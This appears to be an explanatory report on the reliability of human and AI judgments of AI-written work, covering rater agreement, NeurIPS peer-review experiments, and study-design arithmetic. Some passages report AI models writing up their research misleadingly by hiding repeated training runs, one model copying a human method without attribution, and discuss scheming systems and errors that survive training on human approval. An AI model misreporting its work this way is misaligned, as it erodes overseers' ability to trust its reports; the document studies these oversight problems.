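Mohsin reports that the raters scored all 1,050 answers individually. However, 122 of the 125 published averages are exact multiples of 1/21 after rounding, which suggests that each rater gave one score per annual report, covering all ten answers. Each alpha would then rest on only 21 items. If the true agreement were zero, values between about −.12 and .15 would be unsurprising, and all 25 fall in that range. (This analysis and the coefficient below are not in the paper.)

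The raters did agree about some differences between models. All five gave Gemini the lowest average for conciseness, yet alpha for conciseness was at most .05. Calculating alpha within each model removes the differences between models, so it measures only whether raters agree about differences among one model's outputs, such as whether Gemini was wordier about Apple than about Tesla. The raters did not agree on that, perhaps because Gemini was about equally wordy on both.

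With the model as the object of measurement, the raters' averages over all five qualities have a generalizability coefficient of about .66. With five raters and five models, the 95% interval runs from 0 to .96, which is too wide to establish whether the averages distinguish the models reliably. Mohsin's data still give reason not to trust any one rater's score for a single set of answers.

### What rubrics leave out

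Mohsin's raters had to decide how clear an answer was, and people can disagree about that even when given the same definition of clarity. LH-Bench's judges often had to decide whether something had happened. This second kind of rubric criterion reduces rater variance because it leaves less to judge, but it also limits what the score can measure.

GDPval's raters considered style, layout and relevance as well as correctness, and Claude Opus 4.1 owed much of its success to how its documents looked. A rubric that lists the required sections and figures would not measure that advantage, while one that gives points for a clean layout might reward it too much.

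LH-Bench's process rubrics could also reward following instructions over producing good work, because the judges scored agents against the same workflow instructions the agents had received. An agent that skips a step and still builds a good page loses points. Gemini's agent scored highest of the three for checking its builds, although its pages scored lowest for quality.

Adding up points can also hide a serious error. A care plan that meets nine of ten equally weighted criteria scores 90%, even if the one it fails is avoiding a dangerous dose. FrontierCode's essential requirements guard against this, but only if the rubric's author foresees the error. GDPval's professionals could reject a deliverable for a fault nobody had listed.

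The verdicts of GDPval's automated grader, like FrontierCode's scores, may depend on who wrote the rubric. A second expert from the occupation reviewed each rubric, which should catch some omissions.

GDPval's raters also wrote detailed reasons for their verdicts. When all three professionals disagreed with the automated grader, those reasons could show whether the rubric was incomplete or the grader had misapplied it.

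## AI-written research judged by experts

Research takes longer to check than almost any other work AI systems produce. An expert can read a paper in an afternoon, but checking whether its main result is true may require rerunning weeks of experiments. The best large-scale evidence on how much experts agree when judging research papers comes from papers written by people. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice had two separate committees review the same submissions.

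### Two committees for one paper

In 2014, the conference's program chairs picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each one to two independent committees, with at least three reviewers on each. The chairs analysed the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021). The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment without telling the reviewers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes this second experiment.

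| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Kappa | .33 | .34 |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | .55 | .59 |

The papers do not include the kappas and the chance figure for 2014. The 2021 results count 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed 26.6% of the time and kappa falls to .31.

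A single acceptance is therefore weak evidence of quality. In 2021, a paper had a 23% chance of acceptance by any one committee. That chance was 49% if the other committee had accepted it and 15% if that committee had rejected it. The two sets of committees agreed even less on which papers to select for talks or highlighted presentations. One set chose 29 and the other chose 25, with only three papers in common.

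The 2021 chairs asked committee leaders about the split decisions and received answers on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the answers, the leaders called the paper borderline. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they preferred the other committee's. Some splits were more worrying because one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other had missed, and two committees could both miss such an error.

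The 2014 scores also allow something close to a G study. Cortes and Lawrence modelled each score as the sum of the paper's quality, the reviewer's severity and a residual. The variance components were 1.28 for papers, .24 for severity and 1.27 for the residual. They conclude that, once severity is removed, about half the variation in scores is subjective opinion. But the residual also contains momentary noise.

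These components make reviewing look more reliable than it was. They imply a coefficient of 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27) = .50 for one reviewer, which Cortes and Lawrence treat as consistent with the correlation of .55 between committees. But a committee's score is an average over at least three reviewers, and for three the coefficient should be 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3) = .75. The observed .55 has a standard error of .065, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. (The .75 is not in the paper.)

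One likely reason is that nine tenths of the papers had only one committee. If its members influenced one another or came from the same school of thought, the model counted their shared opinion as the paper's quality. Discussion does not seem to solve this, since the correlation between committees in 2021 was .575 before reviewers discussed the papers and .586 afterwards.

### AI-written papers under review

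Some developers have tested whether AI can do research by submitting AI-written papers to conferences and workshops. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, object that such papers are cheap to generate, so a developer can submit many and report only the successes. Suppose a system writes ten papers, each as good as the average rejected NeurIPS submission. If each has a 15% chance of being accepted by a new committee, the chance that at least one gets in is 1 − .85¹⁰ ≈ 80% (calculated from the 2021 figures).

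Kirgis and colleagues gave an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two NeurIPS 2026 submissions. The submissions were not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answers. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. Each submission's authors, who had spent months on the question, then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

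The authors gave the two papers 2 ("reject") and 1 ("strong reject") out of 6. They were impressed by the literature reviews and engineering, but found the experiments poorly motivated and the writing hard to follow. Both agents started with reasonable ideas, dropped them after small tests, and settled for negative results. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same faults, though stronger models have appeared since.

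Each paper received only one set of scores. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But different graders would probably not have reversed the verdicts, because some of the faults are easy to confirm. Both papers exceeded the page limit, which would have disqualified them before review, and both drew broad conclusions from narrow data.

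AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the experts. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, although it mostly chose "weak reject", which was milder than the experts' verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues note that it may reject everything, a possibility the results can't rule out because neither paper was good. Giving it a strong human paper to review, as METR did with merged patches, would have tested this.

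Data on how well several experts agree about the same AI-written paper are hard to find. The closest evidence is about AI-written peer reviews. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had pairs of experts judge 908 comments, some written by people and the rest by AI systems, from reviews of 27 scientific papers.

| Judgment | Comments by | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
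| Is the comment correct? | People | 84.7% | .12 |
| | AI | 87.6% | .47 |
| How significant is it? | People | 60.2% | .34 |
| | AI | 59.3% | .22 |

The kappas for correctness are low partly because the experts considered most comments correct. They agreed far less often about significance, which they rated on three levels and which depends more on opinion. Judging an AI-written paper involves both, and when the paper has no obvious errors, experts probably disagree mainly about significance.

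### When every reader makes the same mistake

All these figures measure whether experts agree, and experts can agree on something false. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both accept papers based on the number of references, so their decisions would match perfectly and still be wrong.

A misleading write-up can produce this kind of shared error, because every reader sees the same omissions. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a method for training language models. Epoch AI compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method brought no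 real improvement.

The models' write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely. If a useless method is run ten times, its best result averages about 1.5 standard deviations above its true level (a standard statistical result, not a figure from the test). Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them at all. More experts reading only the write-ups would not have solved this. Epoch AI's researchers found the problem by examining the runs and the models' transcripts.

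A larger panel can make a wrong decision more likely. Suppose a paper deserves a 4 (reject) on the ten-point scale that NeurIPS used in 2014, but every reviewer misses the same flaw, so their scores vary around 6 (marginally good enough to accept). The table uses Cortes and Lawrence's variance components and assumes that the reviewers are equally severe.

| Reviewers | Range of 95% of average scores | Generalizability coefficient | Shared error |
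|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 to 8.2 | .50 | 2 points |
| 3 | 4.7 to 7.3 | .75 | 2 points |
| 10 | 5.3 to 6.7 | .91 | 2 points |
| 100 | 5.8 to 6.2 | .99 | 2 points |

The range is wide enough to include the correct score when there is only one reviewer. A study with a hundred reviewers would almost certainly give nearly the same average if repeated, but that average would still be two points too high.

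A shared error that affects some papers more than others also distorts their ranking. Suppose that half the variance between papers, .64 of the 1.28, came from reviewers' shared liking for polished prose, unrelated to quality. The average score could then correlate at most √.5 = .71 with real quality, however many reviewers contributed.

### Hard-to-supervise tasks

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) argue that shared error is a particular danger when AI does research on AI safety. They call a task fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. People can judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. They call a fuzzy task hard-to-supervise if human judgment of it is systematically flawed.

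Safety research contains many such tasks. Researchers cannot give a possibly dangerous system real power to see whether it does harm, so they rely on substitutes such as honesty tests. Someone must then judge how well a good result on the substitute predicts behaviour after release. Someone must also combine many studies into one safety assessment, although the studies may share assumptions.

The second task can go badly wrong even if no single study contains a mistake. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new system is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden goal. Ten studies each halve the odds that it is. If they are independent, the odds fall to 1 in 1,024, a probability of about .1%. Now suppose that all ten depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that the studies are worthless if it is. The probability of scheming is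 then about .9 × .1% + .1 × 50% = 5%, roughly fifty times higher. (Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar case without numbers.)

People make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to contain errors that are harder to find. Training on human approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves those they miss, much as a policy learns to exploit the flaws of a reward model. AI systems may also make mistakes no person would make, or use arguments no person can follow. Copies of one model share their training, so they are likely to repeat one another's errors.

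Some evidence suggests that AI reviewers are not independent of one another. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared reviews of 60 conference papers for text similarity. AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of .88, versus .81 for human reviews. AI reviewers also often used identical phrases about papers with very different content. Similar wording does not prove that the reviews share errors, but three such reviews should not count as three separate opinions.

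The claim that reviewers will struggle more with AI errors than with human ones is still a prediction. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, and the experts who graded the two AI-written papers easily found faults. The experts who judged review comments also agreed more about which AI comments were correct than about which human ones were. This is some evidence that AI errors are not yet harder to recognize, but it doesn't account for errors that both experts missed.

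In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith points out that evaluators can examine how research was produced as well as the research itself. He is fairly optimistic about safety research that resembles other empirical sciences, partly because companies that want to automate those sciences will have a commercial reason to solve the same evaluation problems. He expects more difficulty with research that resembles philosophy or forecasting, where humans themselves have a worse record. He therefore disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues mainly about how much of safety research ordinary experiments can check.

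### Bottlenecks in human supervision

A related AISI paper covers human supervision of AI more generally. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, name five bottlenecks:

- biased judgment that depends on context
- plural and contested values
- limited attention and throughput
- limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise
- verification limited by the rater's expertise

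Contested values cause open disagreement, which lowers kappa. Limited attention causes random error when reviewers skip different pages, and shared error when they all skip the appendix. Limited expertise can cause a whole panel to miss the same flaw. Bias can also be shared, for example when every rater sees the same number first and keeps their judgment too close to it (anchoring). *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal from an overlapping group, notes that researchers have rarely applied what psychologists know about such distortions to judgments of open-ended text.

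AISI asks in its *Cognitive Science* research agenda whether pooling raters' judgments, giving more weight to confident raters or letting raters talk to each other first would reduce systematic error. The NeurIPS data offer a little evidence on confidence and discussion. In 2021, discussion barely changed how closely the committees' scores agreed. For papers accepted in 2014, later citations correlated more strongly with reviewers' confidence (.25) than with their quality scores (.05). Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers felt more confident about clearly written papers, so the result does not show that confident reviewers are more often right.

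### Planted errors, replication and measured outcomes

Detecting errors that raters share requires some knowledge of the right answer from a source other than the raters. One way to get it is to plant errors. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an AI agent hide mistakes in a set of research papers and having reviewers try to find them with AI assistance.

The most useful result would be the share of errors that every reviewer missed. Suppose five reviewers each find 60% of 50 planted errors. If the errors are equally hard to find and the reviewers work independently, the chance that all five miss a given error is 0.4⁵ ≈ 1%, so the panel should miss about half an error on average. If instead 30 errors are obvious and no reviewer can find the other 20, each reviewer still finds 60%, but the panel misses 20. A test with planted errors can reveal this shared blind spot, which agreement figures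 would not show.

Planting errors in AI-written research can measure how reliably expert reviewers catch mistakes, but only the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant. Reviewers might catch every reversed sign and mislabelled chart and still miss the subtler mistakes that remain after training on human approval. Reviewers who know about the test will probably also read more carefully than usual.

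The overlap between two independent panels' findings can provide a rough estimate of how many real problems both missed. In 2021, one set of NeurIPS committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers for ethical concerns and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. If all the flags were justified and the committees worked independently, each set found about one problem in seven, which implies 23 × 22/3 ≈ 170 papers with a problem. Some flags were probably mistaken, which would make the estimate too high. Concerns that nobody recognizes would make it too low, so the method fails for errors that reviewers share.

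Replication can expose mistakes that nobody anticipated. If a method's apparent gain came from lucky training runs, for example, it may disappear when a second team reruns the experiment. But a team that reuses the original code will also reproduce its bugs, and a team that writes new code may still rely on the same faulty benchmark. Replication can also miss an error that a whole field shares. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, and repeating work that assumed this would not have corrected them. They gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

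Bowkis and colleagues also propose using finished research projects whose results appeared after a model's training data ends. Experts could judge the AI's answer before seeing the real one, which would test the experts as well as the AI. Such projects soon become unsuitable because newer models may be trained on the results. By the time Epoch AI published its test, newer models had probably been trained on the human method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partially copying that method without attribution.

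Measured outcomes don't require expert opinion, but people still have to choose what to measure. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain before Epoch AI adjusted for slower training, and 15% after. Citations are a weaker measure, since they reflect attention as well as quality. Cortes and Lawrence found that reviewers' scores were unrelated to later citations among 414 papers accepted in 2014, but that the correlation was .22 among 680 rejected papers they could trace. They conclude that reviewers recognize weak papers better than strong ones, though scores also vary less among accepted papers, which lowers any correlation.

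Outcomes are hardest to use in safety research, because the one that matters most may come too late. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) scored AI researchers with public benchmarks and automated audits, so its results did not depend on experts' opinions of the write-ups. But the paper acknowledges that these scores are only proxies for how a system behaves once people use it, and that its findings may not extend to open-ended research. Someone still has to judge how far to trust the proxies, and Bowkis and colleagues expect experts to make correlated errors on this task, among others.

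## How many raters and how much reading to pay for

Paying more experts to read AI outputs reduces random error but not the errors the experts share. The size of the reduction depends on whether the money goes to more raters, more outputs or more pages of each output, and few researchers seem to work this out in advance. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined 284 computational linguistics conference papers from 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate medium-length or long AI-written text. The median number of raters was three, and the median sample was 170 items. Only 51% of the papers with several raters reported how well the raters agreed. None used a power analysis, which calculates how large a sample must be to detect a difference of a given size.

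The review has measurement error of its own. In a test on five papers, its coders matched the lead authors' answers to yes-or-no questions 81% of the time, with a kappa of .51. Errors of that size could shift the percentages but would hardly change the overall pattern.

With only 170 comparisons, a small difference between two systems is hard to detect. If the systems are equally good, the measured win rate has a 95% interval of about 7.5 points either side of 50%. An 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55% requires about 780 comparisons. These calculations are not in the review. Both figures treat the comparisons as independent, which is too optimistic when the same three people make all of them.

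### More outputs or more raters per output

Two recommendations from Google researchers appear to conflict. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) says that one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often take more than ten. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) recommends only one rater per item.

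Korn and Welty's advice comes from simulations in which two models predict human ratings of short items, such as social media comments rated for toxicity. The simulations test how many ratings it takes to detect that one model is slightly worse. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough to detect this on every dataset for at least one way of scoring the models, almost always with more than ten raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) found that collecting as many as 100 ratings per item, each from a different rater, could be the best use of a fixed number of ratings.

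A hypothetical example shows why these comparisons need so many raters. Suppose 30% of people consider a comment toxic. One model predicts 30%, and a worse one predicts 10%. If only one person rates the comment, the observed share is either 0% or 100%. The correct prediction is then off by 42 points on average and the wrong one by only 34, so the worse model looks better. With a hundred ratings, the observed share is close to 30%, and the better model's error is much smaller. Korn and Welty find that when a model only has to match the majority verdict, adding items generally helps more than adding raters.

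Riley and colleagues had a different aim, which was to rank translation systems by their average scores. If each system supplies N outputs and K raters read each one, the random error in its average is

(variance between outputs)/N + (variance between readings of the same output)/(N × K)

This leaves out the system-by-rater interaction. A fixed budget sets the total number of readings, N × K, so the contribution from repeated readings is the same however the budget is divided. The contribution from outputs shrinks as N grows, so one reading per output is best.

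In simulations based on nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators, studies with one rating per document ranked translation systems more consistently than studies with two ratings on half as many documents. Consistency also improved when one rater scored every system's translation of the same document, because the rater's severity and the document's difficulty then cancel out. For English to German, it roughly doubled. However, the simulated studies all drew on the same six or seven raters per language pair, so they can't show how the ranking would change with different raters.

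Ignoring who gave each rating makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, showed this by simulating new studies with resampled ratings from 123 people who had each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was .045 when one panel judged every conversation, but .019 when each conversation had new raters.

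In a second dataset, where the same people rated all 20 comments in a batch, detecting a difference in accuracy took 2,500 ratings rather than 500 once the batches were taken into account. Only a few totals were tested (including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500), so the true increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold.

Averaging out the system-by-rater interaction takes more raters, but twenty who each read different reports reduce it as much as twenty who all read the same ones. Having several raters per output is still better when the decision concerns a single output, or when each new output is expensive to start on, as with the books in OpenAI's study.

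### Reading time for one report

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, a single rater choosing between two reports had a reliability of .43. By the Spearman–Brown formula, reaching .80 takes six raters. The table converts this into hours, using the suggested time from that study, the average times from Hwang and colleagues, and the reading time for whole books.

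| What each rater does | Time per rater | Time for six raters |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two reports quickly | 10 to 15 minutes | 1 to 1.5 hours |
| Reads two reports more fully and ranks them | 32 minutes | 3.2 hours |
| Also judges relevance, coverage and citations | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Reads a whole book before judging summaries | over 12 hours | over 72 hours |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few raters. The second raises reliability from .43 to .60, while the sixth raises it only from .79 to .82.

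The table assumes a single-rater reliability of .43 in every row, although slower reading may make raters more reliable. If 32 minutes of reading raised it to .60, three raters would be enough. Together they would need 96 minutes, only slightly more than the 75 that six quick raters need, and each would have more time to notice false citations, which quick readers may all miss.

### Reading time for comparing systems

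Comparing systems requires more variance components than anyone has published for long reports, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose that in one reading, after removing rater severity and task difficulty, 10% of the variance comes from systems, 33% from the system-by-task interaction, 5% from the system-by-rater interaction and 52% from the residual. One reading has a reliability of .43 as a measure of the report (10% + 33%), as above, but only .10 as a measure of the system. The system-by-rater variance is half the system variance, a ratio between those Anand found for experts and crowd workers judging summaries.

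Let n raters each read both systems' reports on k tasks, with different tasks for each rater. The relative error variance is

5/n + (33 + 52)/(n × k)

A coefficient of .80 requires an error variance of at most 2.5, a quarter of the system variance. The table shows the hours needed to reach it if two reports take 32 minutes. The last column adds 4 hours of training per rater, roughly the time the 20 practice pairs in the preference study would take.

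| Raters | Tasks per rater | Hours, different tasks | Hours, all raters on the same tasks | Hours, different tasks plus training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no number is enough | – | – | – |
| 3 | 34 | 54 | 98 | 66 |
| 4 | 17 | 36 | 79 | 52 |
| 5 | 12 | 32 | 77 | 52 |
| 10 | 5 | 27 | 107 | 67 |
| 20 | 2 | 21 | 171 | 101 |

Two raters can never reach a reliability of .80, because their differing preferences alone account for all the error that level allows. Adding raters reduces the reading time as long as they read different tasks, but training costs make four or five raters the cheapest choice. At the $31 an hour that Hwang and colleagues paid, 52 hours would cost about $1,600.

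A coefficient of .80 may not be enough to tell two particular systems apart. An error variance of 2.5 gives a minimum detectable difference of 1.96 × √(2 × 2.5) = 4.4, or 1.4 standard deviations of system quality. Only about a third of randomly chosen pairs of systems differ by at least that much. Halving the minimum detectable difference takes four times as many raters with the same number of tasks each, which means 20 raters and 128 hours of reading. A company choosing between two similar systems may do better to pick the cheaper one.

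### Dividing a report among raters

Studies can also save time by having each rater read only part of a report. Pages then become a facet. A rater who reads few pages judges the report on a small sample. Every rater also needs time to understand the question, the summary and the structure of the report, so if many raters each read only a few pages, they spend most of their time on this preparation.

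Suppose that n raters each score k randomly chosen pages, no page goes to more than one rater, and the report's score is the average. Let A be the variance between the raters' overall opinions of this report. Let B be the variance between its pages plus the variance of raters' reactions to single pages. The error variance is

A/n + B/(n × k)

Each rater costs a fixed orientation time F plus a time c per page. A total time T therefore pays for n = T/(F + ck) raters, and the error becomes

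(F + ck)(A + B/k)/T = (FA + cB + cAk + FB/k)/T

Only cAk and FB/k depend on the number of pages. As k grows, cAk rises and FB/k falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

k = √[(F/c) × (B/A)]

Each rater should therefore read more pages if orientation takes a long time or if quality varies widely from page to page, and fewer if raters differ strongly from one another. For a sixty-page report, suppose orientation takes 20 minutes and each page takes 5. Let A be 1 and B be 4, with half of B coming from the pages and half from raters' reactions. The best number of pages per rater is then √(4 × 4) = 4. The table compares ways to spend six hours.

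| Pages per rater | Minutes per rater | Raters | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 14 | .32 |
| 2 | 30 | 12 | .22 |
| 4 | 40 | 9 | .19 |
| 8 | 60 | 6 | .22 |
| 20 | 120 | 3 | .37 |
| 60 | 320 | 1 | 1.03 |

(The values allow for the report's limited length, which lowers each by 2/60 = .03 and does not change the best number of pages.) Anything from two to eight pages works almost as well as the best number, so a planner needs only rough estimates of A and B. Having one person read everything works far worse, because no other rater's opinion offsets theirs.

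The same formula applies to tasks. With 4 hours of training, 32 minutes per task and the variance components from the previous example, it gives √[(240/32) × (85/5)] ≈ 11 tasks per rater, close to the 12 in the row for five raters.

The savings depend on the raters reading different pages. If all nine read the same four pages, the error rises from .19 to .63, because the error from the choice of pages no longer averages out across raters. Measuring agreement between the raters would not reveal the problem.

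### Evidence on partial reading

The best direct test of partial reading is *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), which had three raters check 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles, clause by clause, for statements that the source did not support. The summaries were short, at a little over 200 words, but the sources ran to several thousand. Krishna and colleagues then discarded random parts of the judgments to see how much the scores changed.

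When each rater checked half the clauses, the ranking of the summaries had a Kendall's tau of .78 to .89 with the ranking from all the clauses. The standard deviation between raters' scores rose by 30–40%. Giving each rater a different random half was more accurate than giving everyone the same half, as the formula predicts. Three raters with different random halves together cover about seven clauses in eight.

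Those correlations are inflated because the full set of judgments includes the half being compared with it. Even if all the summaries were equally good and every judgment were independent noise, half of the judgments would have a tau of about .50 with the full set (a calculation not in the paper). The result still supports partial reading, but less strongly than a tau near .9 suggests.

*LongEval* also gives a rough idea of how long raters take to get oriented in a source. Without help finding the relevant passage, raters took a median of 116 seconds for each of the first five clauses and 41 seconds per clause overall. The extra time on the first five adds up to about six minutes, enough to check about nine more clauses. Highlighting likely passages sped up the first clauses but had almost no effect on accuracy, and most of the raters questioned said they still had to read the whole source.

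The test covered only factual faithfulness, and Krishna and colleagues warn that partial checking may fail when a summary contains very few errors. They found many errors in summaries from that time, but current systems make fewer.

No one seems to have repeated the test on long AI reports, but *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded which words raters moved their mouse over while comparing two chatbot answers. Raters often decided before they finished reading. They skipped an average of 22 words in the answer they rejected and 16 in the one they chose, mostly near the end. Raters therefore read only part of the text even when nobody plans it, and they tend to skip the same parts, whereas randomly assigned pages spread their attention evenly.

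In *DeepFact*, specialists checked 40 claims per report, selected for importance and risk, because a report can contain hundreds of claims and a single one can take hours to verify. This is a sensible way to look for serious errors, but the share of false claims in such a sample overstates the share in the whole report. An analyst estimating the overall share would have to give less weight to the kinds of claim the selection favoured. *DeepFact* also did not compare the sampled verdicts with a check of every claim, so it does not show how much the sample missed.

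### False claims that a sample misses

A sample can estimate a report's average quality well and still miss its worst error. Suppose 2 of a report's 100 claims are false and a rater checks 8 at random, as many as Hwang and colleagues' experts checked at most. The chance that both false claims are among the 92 unchecked ones is

(92/100) × (91/99) = .85

The rater therefore finds at least one of the false claims only 15% of the time. Raising that to 95% takes 78 checks. If 10 claims were false, 25 checks would be enough, so reports with fewer false claims need more checks.

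Finding no errors is also weak evidence that the report is accurate. If all eight claims are true, the report could still contain as many as 30 false ones (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval).

These figures assume that raters recognize every false claim they check. *DeepFact*'s specialists were 60.8% accurate on hidden test claims with known answers, four fifths of which were unsupported. If any verdict other than "supported" counted as correct for an unsupported claim, the specialists caught between 51% and 76% of the unsupported claims, depending on how they did on the rest. A specialist with that record who checked all 100 claims would have a 76% to 94% chance of finding at least one of the two false ones, and a 26% to 58% chance of finding both. One such reader therefore can't reach 95%, even by checking every claim. (None of these calculations are in the paper.)

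The specialists were more accurate when they settled disputes. In later rounds, an AI agent checked the claims and gave evidence wherever it disagreed with the current verdict, and the specialists decided which side was right. After four rounds, accuracy on the test claims rose to 90.9%. This suggests letting an AI system check every claim and paying experts to read only the disputed ones. However, this method would miss errors that the agent and the experts share. The researchers also planted most of the test errors, which may be easier for an agent to find than real ones.

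Some defects are invisible on any single page. Suppose page 10 of a sixty-page report contradicts page 50. A rater who reads four random pages has a (4 × 3)/(60 × 59) = 0.3% chance of reading both. With nine such raters, each reading different pages, there is a 3% chance that at least one reads both, although together they read more than half the report. These raters will not notice a missing topic either, because each can assume that it appears elsewhere.

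*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for AI research reports, scores seven dimensions of quality. Five require a judgment of the whole document, and the other two come from checking individual claims against sources. Even the claims are not fully independent, because a sentence without a citation may rely on a source cited several paragraphs earlier. A rater who receives only one page would mark such a sentence as unsupported.

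Passage sampling therefore works for comparing the average quality of systems, but not for approving a single report on which someone's safety depends. At least two people should read such a report in full, and someone should check every claim that could do serious harm.

### Planning a study

The variance components should come from a crossed pilot, as Brennan recommends. The pilot should include several systems even if the main study will compare only two. With two systems and four raters, the 95% interval for the interaction's mean square runs from about a third of the estimate to 14 times the estimate. With six systems and five raters, the interval is .6 to 2.1 times the estimate. At 16 minutes per report, the five raters would need about 32 hours in total to rate four tasks for each of the six systems, the same as the main study in the example above. The pilot ratings can count towards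 the main study if the instructions stay the same.

The plan should allow for the pilot overestimating reliability. In *PainterBench*, Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026) had crowd workers rate the creativity of drawings by AI agents and wanted a reliability of at least .75. Their pilot on 30 drawings gave a single-rater reliability of .33, which calls for seven raters per drawing. They planned for the lower end of the 95% interval, .21, and hired twelve. In the main study, twelve raters reached .80, which implies a single-rater reliability of only .25. Seven raters would have reached about .70, short of the target. The .80 excludes differences in how severely raters score, which the pilot counted as error, so the shortfall would have been at least that large by the pilot's measure. Their interval covered the uncertainty from sampling drawings but not from sampling raters, so even its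 lower end may have been too high.

With the components and their intervals, the planner can calculate the error of each affordable design and choose the best. Stanford AIMS Lab treats this as an optimization problem of finding the numbers of items and raters that give the highest coefficient for each budget. The planner should also repeat the calculation with the upper end of the interval for the system-by-rater interaction. If the best design then changes from five raters to fifteen, the pilot was too small to determine how many raters to use.

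Even if the chosen design gives each output to one rater, a second should read some of them to check agreement. Riley and colleagues' two datasets show a good and a bad way to group raters. For English to German, seven raters worked in overlapping groups of three (A, B and C, then B, C and D, and so on), so shared documents link all seven. For English to Chinese, two groups of three shared no documents, so nothing links the two groups. In *DRBench Pro*, ten raters worked in groups of three, with one group per topic, so whether all ten are linked depends on which raters shared topics.

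In the earlier example with five raters and 60 tasks, each rater could also rate two of the next rater's tasks, and the last rater could rate two of the first's. That adds ten readings, or about five hours. If raters agree less on these tasks than they did in the pilot, the researchers can hire more raters. They should base that decision only on the agreement, because if they keep adding raters until one system wins, they will declare a winner too often.
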